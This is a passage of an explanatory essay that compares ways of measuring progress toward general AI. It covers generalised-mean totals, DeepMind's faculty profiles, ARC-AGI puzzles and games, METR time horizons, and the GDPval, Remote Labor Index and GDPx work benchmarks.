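where each x is a domain score between 0 and 1. To calculate it, raise every score to the power p, average the results, then undo the power. With p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more and high scores make up for them less.

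GPT-5's domain scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. With p = 0.5, the formula averages their square roots, which gives about 0.70, and squares that average to get 0.49, or 49%. At p = 0 the formula would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its storage score is zero. The harmonic mean, at p = −1, is also zero.

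The table shows how the result would change if GPT-5 had scored slightly more on long-term storage and the same on everything else.

| Power p | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 9% | 37% |

A system that scored 57% in every domain would get 57% in every row, so the gap between the top and bottom rows roughly measures how uneven a system's scores are across domains.

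Which row to trust depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A student who is weak at geometry can make up the marks in algebra, but in a job that lasts for months, someone who forgets each working day overnight cannot make up for it by being quicker at sums. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which supports the lower rows better than the plain average they use.

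But the lower rows depend far too heavily on how testers score near-total failure. The smallest step on the published scale is one point out of ten, which a system could earn by exactly recalling short texts, such as a phone number, two days later. That one point would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 49%. Averaging over every power from −1 to 1, as a compromise, gives GPT-5 about 22%, and the extra point would raise that to about 48%. It's hard to believe that remembering a phone number brings a machine so much closer to general intelligence. The stricter averages are useful as warnings that a system does very badly in some area, but their exact values mean little when the underlying scores are so coarse.

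### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues, whose framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, avoid the problem with a total score by not calculating one. They argue that earlier attempts, including the ten-domain score, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their list of ten "faculties" draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. The last two faculties in the table combine the others.

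| Faculty | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising objects, following speech |
| Generation | Writing, speaking, controlling a computer |
| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Picking up a skill through practice or by watching others |
| Memory | Recalling events, remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from premises |
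| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back an impulse, switching approach |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Interpreting a social situation and responding suitably |

Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, though it makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score. They want testers to measure it everywhere, but they note that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues separate working memory from long-term storage, as psychologists do for people. Burnell and colleagues suspect that this division reflects how the human brain works and may not apply to machines, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Throughout their framework, they likewise assess what a system can accomplish and ignore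 how it does so.

The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Some tasks should be easy for people and others very hard, and the formats should vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible. The tasks should be held out, or kept private, so that no system can train on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

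Second, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should match the demographics of the adult population, but everyone in it should have completed at least upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues want to capture the wide range of human ability among people whose knowledge and skills have had time to develop. This is a lower standard than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults. A system could beat most people with a secondary education at solving legal problems and still be much worse than a lawyer.

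In the third stage, testers rank the system against a sample of people on each faculty. If the system does better than 620 out of 1,000 people at reasoning, it is at the 62nd percentile for reasoning. The ten percentiles together form its profile.

Burnell and colleagues explain how they would interpret three possible profiles. A system below the human sample's median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each, and is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

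The second and third profiles set a minimum for every faculty, so a strength in one cannot make up for a weakness in another. In effect, a system is judged by its lowest score, which the generalised mean also approaches as p falls without limit. The results therefore depend heavily on measuring the weakest faculty accurately. Burnell and colleagues ask testers to report the uncertainty in every score. This uncertainty can come from poor tasks, tests that don't isolate the intended ability, and the randomness of AI systems, which may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time.

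Percentiles can mislead too. If nearly every adult scores 98 or 99 out of 100 on a memory task, a system that scores 97 will rank near the bottom, even though the difference would rarely matter in practice.

The profiles in the paper describe three hypothetical systems, so they illustrate the method but do not show how any real system performs. Burnell and colleagues did not think existing benchmarks were good enough to produce profiles of real systems, because many are fully public and their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition has large gaps.

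Google launched a competition on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests, to fill those gaps and a fifth in executive functions. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests and try them on leading models. Half of the $200,000 prize fund was for the top two entries in each of the five categories, and half was for the four best entries overall. Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. A good entry would supply a test for one faculty, but a profile also requires the human sample and tests for the other nine faculties.

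### Do human abilities fit machines?

CHC theory describes how people differ. It groups tests into abilities when the same people tend to do well on them, and a machine that works differently may not share those groupings. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' working memory tests, the system has to repeat a short list such as "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair", or put the nonsense words in alphabetical order. A person has to hold the words in mind, but a language model still has the whole list in its input when it answers, so the task tests a model's memory much less than a person's.

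Raven's matrices provide better evidence of the same problem. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text rather than pictures. Models also did much worse on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic, a change that people with normal sight would hardly notice. A test that mainly measures reasoning in people was apparently measuring visual perception in the models. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this case by scoring the verbal and visual versions separately, but they could do so only because someone had noticed that results on the two versions could differ.

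A test designed for people can even rank models the wrong way round. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a comparison between language models' scores on human psychological tests and their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. This shows that a test which works on people needs checking again before anyone relies on it for machines. Checking that its scores are consistent is not enough, because a test can give the same wrong answer every time. Sexism and racism are attitudes, not abilities, so the result doesn't show that the ten-domain score fails in the same way.

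Both groups acknowledge limits to the comparison with humans. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts how people do on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, so they give it no extra weight. Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines. They also expect machines to have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with laser light (lidar). They call their list a starting point and say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

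That last gap seems the most serious. If a low attention score predicted that a system would fail at long office tasks, it would hardly matter whether its "attention" resembled a person's.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because the total depends on how the domains are divided. People learn general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics at school, and GPT-5 was excellent at all three. If these formed one domain and the other seven stayed the same, the same answers would give GPT-5 a total of 47% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 19% instead of 27%.

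Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, and accept that many other weightings are possible. They also describe the total as a convenience that could mislead. This is a fair defence of the framework but not of the totals, which people quote much more often than the domain scores. The totals are good evidence that GPT-5 was broader than GPT-4, since GPT-5 scored at least as high in every domain and would come out ahead under any weights. But the 57% figure itself depends on the weights chosen, so it is poor evidence of how close GPT-5 was to general intelligence.

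### Could an AGI fail the test?

A deaf person would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and some for working memory, without being any less generally intelligent. So people don't need a score of 100% to be generally intelligent, and it is unclear why machines should. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every dimension, which is more than a college degree implies, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short. They acknowledge that their examples are all in English and assume a particular culture.

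A harder problem is that the ban on outside tools in the memory tests assumes testers can tell a mind from its aids. A system could consist of four programs that are each useless alone but together do a job, remember colleagues and learn from mistakes. If one of them is a database, testers might disconnect it as a tool and record a zero for memory, which would be like testing a person after removing part of their brain.

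Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that searching a store of documents is a "capability contortion", in which a strength covers for a missing ability, and does not replace the integrated memory needed for real learning. They suggest that this memory could come from a module outside the original network that continually adjusts the model to absorb new experience. But they give no general rule for telling such a module from a contortion. They also ran GPT-5 in a mode that let it reason at length before answering, and one could call that a contortion too, in which fluent writing makes up for weak logic.

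A system might also score 100% and still not be generally intelligent. Todd suspects that it would lack abilities that are hard to turn into a benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by defining tasks instead of fixed sets of questions. They usually treat a high score on a named benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, so testers can switch to better questions as these appear. Two testers may therefore give the same system different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable.

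## What do puzzles built to be unfamiliar measure?

A developer who knows which abilities are on a psychologist's list can train a system for each of them. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to prevent this by using problems that nobody can practise for. He published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. AI systems initially did very badly on the first two, but the best now solve most of each. How much these results show about general intelligence depends on what the problems require and how the systems came to solve them.

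### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles made of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and two attempts to draw its output with every cell correct.

In a made-up puzzle in this format, the first input shows three separate blue shapes on a black background and a single red cell in the corner. The output shows only the largest shape, now red. From this pair alone, the rule could be "keep the largest shape and make it red". In the second pair, the corner cell and the output shape are both green, so the colour must come from the corner. The test input has five shapes and a yellow corner cell, so the answer is the largest shape in yellow.

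To solve this puzzle, the solver has to see touching cells as one object and know that objects differ in size, but needs no language or facts about the world. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call this kind of knowledge Core Knowledge in *ARC Prize 2025*. It includes simple geometry and counting, which children typically pick up before the age of four, and the Foundation publishes training puzzles that introduce all of it. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't reveal the answer to another.

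The rules in ARC-AGI-2 have more steps than those in ARC-AGI-1. In the made-up puzzle, the solver might also have to give the shape a quarter turn for every hole in it. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical report on the third version. Each puzzle in the final ARC-AGI-2 set was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

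### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short video games, each with several levels. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural signs such as green for "go", and nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

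The Foundation designed the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game called cd82, which involves all four. The player sees a bucket and, in the top left corner, a small picture. The player explores by pressing keys and finds that one turns the bucket and another pours paint. Modelling is working out that the bucket has to face the right way before it pours. The player must also set a goal, by guessing that the aim is to copy the picture, and then plan the turns and pours that will do it.

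Eight of the 11 people who tried the puzzle cd82 finished all six levels. By its fourth move, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had found the key that turns the bucket, and by its sixth it had found the key that pours, but it never used the two together to copy the picture.

The designers tried to make each game unlike the others. To check this, they asked whether a single program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

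### Scoring by moves

A system that tries every sequence of keys will win some levels eventually. The Foundation therefore scores how few moves a system needs:

level score = (h / a)², capped at 1.15

Here a is the number of moves the system took and h is the median number taken by people who finished the level. If the median is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others.

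An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. If it takes twice as many moves as the human baseline on those four levels, it gets 17%. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

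Under this rule, a model can write pages of reasoning between two moves without losing a point. That fits Chollet's definition, which concerns how much experience a learner needs, but it leaves out other kinds of efficiency, such as cost. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 to run on 55 of the games in September 2026, or roughly $475 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $15 to $20 a game.

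### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. The participants knew no more about the games than the AI systems did. They had 90-minute sessions and one attempt at each game, and received about $130 for attending plus $5 for each game they solved.

The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. This does not mean that a typical person can finish them all. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 people finished one of these games, bp35. The private games, which count for the official scores, are harder.

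A system that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical tester, because it has finished every level of every game about as efficiently as the people who completed that level. This makes high AI scores more impressive than they look. The early 2026 comparison, with humans at 100% and AI at less than 1%, likewise measured AI systems against the combined successes of a group of people.

### How scores rose

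*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, even as language models grew much larger. Scores rose once developers built models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, and systems that train on a puzzle's own examples while solving it. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The benchmark apparently measured something that more training data alone did not supply, which is a point in its favour.

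The scores below for ARC-AGI-3 are on the Foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, NVARC | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, Yi-Chia Chen | 91.25% |
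| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The o3 score comes from the paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2, and the Opus 4.5 score comes from ARC Prize (2025). The July figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September figure from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the Foundation released on 4 December.

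Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, systems built on commercial models had scored between 84.6% and 95.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Four contest teams passed the 85% target in December, and the Foundation is now retiring the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a different harness, which preserves its reasoning between moves.

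### Practising for the unfamiliar

The Foundation keeps the scored puzzles private so that no model can memorise the answers. Chollet and colleagues think that developers can now get round this, deliberately or not, because the private puzzles in the first two versions resemble the public ones. A developer can use a model to generate and solve similar puzzles, check the answers by computer, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model will have trained on ones similar to most of the private set and will have little left to learn during the test. This is overfitting that depends on knowledge of the whole family of puzzles rather than of individual answers.

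The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

That is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, which is unsurprising because the training puzzles have been public since 2019. The evidence doesn't show that Google trained for the test, and Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell how much the exposure helped. Still, nobody can now read a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as a pure measure of how well a system learns.

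ARC-AGI-3 reduces the problem by making the 110 private games deliberately different from the 25 public ones. The public games are easier and leave out many of the private games' mechanics. But a developer could still generate thousands of lookalike games for training, and outsiders rarely know what a company has trained on. The scores alone can't show whether GPT-6 Astra's leap over GPT-5.6 Sol in September reflects better learning, more practice at similar games, or both.

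### Small systems with substantial scores

Some of the systems that do well on the grid puzzles are tiny. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, has only 76,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It starts each puzzle untrained, learns only from that puzzle's examples, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got nearly the same scores with a small network trained from scratch for 67 cents.

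Others do better on ARC-AGI-2. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% for a system with 48 million parameters, and a 76-million-parameter model scored 35.69% in the 2026 contest. Case and Danger's program in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that fit the examples and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each.

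These small systems turn grids into other grids, and nobody would call them generally intelligent, so a substantial score on ARC-AGI doesn't require general intelligence. A very high score might, since none of these systems scores above 36% on ARC-AGI-2.

The score is also an imperfect measure of learning efficiency, which Chollet set out to test. CompressARC starts with no experience and learns from about three examples. A frontier model solves far more puzzles, but only after training on a vast amount of text and perhaps many similar puzzles. The benchmark ranks CompressARC far below the frontier model, even though CompressARC may be the more efficient learner.

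### Entries built from many parts

The leading contest entries are much larger and more elaborate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contests' public leaderboards. It uses an open-source language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. For a grid puzzle, several agents separately write and test programs that might produce the right output, and another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In a game, each agent tests guesses about the rules a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

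Some of the credit therefore belongs to Frieder. People playing an unfamiliar game don't need an engineer to tell them to remember what they have ruled out. But the system did no training on the test games and had no learned strategy for exploring them, so it still had to discover each game's rules. Keeping notes and testing guesses would also help with many tasks besides puzzles.

Giving a model more tools doesn't always help, either. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June with a small open model running inside deliberately simple software. The model played the games by writing and running its own code. The team found that hand-crafted tools made it perform worse, and credited its gains to better base models and the ability to see the board as an image.

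### Astra's models of the games

How a system wins can be better evidence than its score. The Decoder describes the Foundation's analysis of 160 game runs by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which scored below 1%. The models often treated a new game as if it were an old one such as Tetris or Breakout. The game ka59 is about pushing and matching shapes, but Opus played it on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work. Opus treated the win as confirmation and got stuck on the second level.

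According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra in September, by contrast, turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with the mechanics written as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

In July, Zeng and colleagues had got similar behaviour from earlier models with a harness called Schema. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Their system scored about 99% on the public games. Astra apparently did something similar without a harness that required it.

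This is the best evidence that the gains on ARC-AGI-3 involve real learning, because a system that has only memorised similar games has less need to write down the rules of a new one and correct them. But the games suit this method unusually well. Their designers built each one from a few consistent rules, and the board stays the same while the player thinks. It is much harder to write down rules that explain the behaviour of the wholesaler's customers, who order less for reasons they may not explain.

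### From solving ARC-AGI to general intelligence

A system that matches people on 110 unfamiliar games has learned 110 small skills as efficiently as they do, but the Foundation's definition of AGI requires that efficiency for every skill a human can acquire. The games take people a few minutes each, deliberately leave out language and outside knowledge, and don't require players to remember anything from a week earlier. A system with the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues found in GPT-5 could therefore, in principle, get a perfect score.

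Chollet's criterion for AGI is stricter than any single version of the test. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". By that standard, saturating a benchmark closes one known gap between humans and AI but does not prove AGI, because someone may still find another gap.

Low scores are also weaker evidence against general intelligence than the Foundation suggested when it published its human results for ARC-AGI-3. It wrote that AGI had not arrived and called the dataset "the receipt". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82 by July 2026. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness let it keep its earlier reasoning. The best systems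 now match or beat human efficiency on most levels, so the dataset no longer supports the claim that AGI has not arrived, whether or not that claim is true.

### Do the goalposts keep moving?

Critics can object that the Foundation brings out a harder test whenever AI passes the last one. The Foundation replies that each version measures the gap that remains between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". Making the test harder doesn't by itself change the definition of intelligence.

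The reply is mostly fair. Chollet's idea of intelligence has stayed much the same since 2019, and the Foundation did not create the later versions because AI systems had passed the earlier ones. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that the Foundation was already working on ARC-AGI-4 and planning a fifth version in March 2026, when frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation has also made a change that favours AI, lowering the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 from the second-best player on each level to the median player.

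But this way of building tests limits what the scores can show. The designers look for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, so a new version is almost certain to start with low scores. The score of less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the Foundation had found a real weakness, but it didn't measure how close AI was to general intelligence. Within nine months, the best score on the standard harness had passed 80%. Chollet's criterion also depends on how inventive the test designers are. They might run out of ideas while important gaps remain, or keep finding odd tasks that hardly matter.

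The Foundation aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. The Foundation defends earlier versions of the test on the grounds that ordinary people can solve them. If most people can't solve the new tasks either, the Foundation will find it much harder to answer the complaint that it moves the goalposts.

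## What do tests of long tasks and paid work measure?

Most paid work takes much longer than an ARC-AGI-3 game, and it needs language and knowledge of the world. Some benchmarks therefore measure the length of the tasks an AI system can finish, and others measure whether its work is as good as a professional's. These tests are directly relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work". They are weaker evidence of generality, because a system that is capable in only a few fields can still do a great deal of valuable work.

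### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score based on this measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a system's success rate is 50%.

METR starts by timing people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. The AI system then attempts each task six times, and software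 checks the results.

METR then fits a curve to the results, using a formula that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time and p is the chance that the system succeeds, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable system has a higher α, and β measures how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

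Suppose a system attempts ten tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 | 81% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 19% |

With t in hours, the best fit has α and β both equal to 0.73. At two hours, log₂(t) is 1, so the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore two hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which here is about half an hour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

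The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

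### How far the latest horizons can be trusted

| System | Year | 50% horizon (95% interval where published) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The update used a new set of tasks, some far longer than before. Faisal gives a doubling time for horizons of roughly 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

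The interval for Opus 4.6 is very wide because it failed few of the test tasks. If the system in the example had solved nine of its ten eight-hour tasks, the curve would cross 50% beyond the longest task, at a point that depended mostly on the curve's assumed shape. METR acknowledged the shortage of hard tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and in May it labelled all measurements above 16 hours on that task set unreliable.

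Longer tasks don't entirely solve the problem, because it is hard to measure how long they take people. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several engineers for a month each. Nguyen and Fithian report that even in the earlier set of 228 tasks, METR lacked valid human times for 29% and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra, who works at METR, says that the longest tasks are the most likely to have guessed times. In the full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

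The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend itself would be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

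The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take them two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### GDPval: comparing a model's work with an expert's

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI chose the highest-earning occupations within each sector that people do mainly on a computer. Experienced professionals based the 1,320 tasks on documents, spreadsheets, presentations and other things they had produced at work.

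A grader from the same field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by a human expert, and picks the better one or calls a tie. If the model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 15 and loses 45, its win rate is 40%, but it did at least as well as the expert in 55%. Both figures are in use, so the same results can be reported as below or above 50%. Neither figure shows how bad the losses were, because a clumsy paragraph and an invented sales figure can each count as one loss.

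Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists recent results for GDPval-AA, the testing firm's own version of the benchmark. Late in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with a rating of 1,836, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,830 and Alibaba's Qwen4 Max with 1,809. The margins of error exceed 20 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The ratings only compare models with each other, so they don't show how often an expert's work is still better.

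### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses complete commissions from the freelance market. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, game development and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety.

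Human evaluators compare the system's work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the system did at least as well. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of 240 projects, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer systems also ran in better harnesses, with a second AI agent criticising each draft, so better models may not account for all of the improvement. But Anthropic has since released stronger models than Fable 5.

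The RLI results also undermine the assumption behind the time horizon that longer tasks are harder. This is broadly true in software, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects did not fall as the time people needed for them rose, and if anything rose slightly. Current models take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A single time horizon for all remote work would therefore mean very little. METR itself expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

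### GDPx: the most valuable fields

The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx at the start of November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a benchmark for the best models should cover the fields where those models will earn the most. They chose 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and AI research that improves AI, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialist companies helped make the benchmark's 206 tasks.

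Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) lists scores as of 26 November of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

These figures do not mean that AI can do a fifth of the valuable work in these fields, because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models usually fail. Low scores at launch were therefore close to inevitable, as they are for each new version of ARC-AGI. The law and finance tasks also give no partial credit by default, and at launch nearly every model scored exactly zero on them. Safety filters block some requests in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI behave as intended), which lowers the scores of models that might otherwise have done the work. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three fields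 and think either ranking could be called the correct one. The full ranking is a better guide to what a customer can buy, while the second is a better guide to what the model can do.

### Work that is hard to grade

All four tests favour work that people do on a computer from a clear brief. METR's original tasks also need an answer that software can check, which is probably the more serious limitation. Developers can train a model by trial and error on anything a program can mark, so the skills these tasks measure may be the ones that improve fastest. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged AI work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

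Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. These are only two tasks, but both suggest that a week-long time horizon in software does not carry over to deciding what is worth doing.

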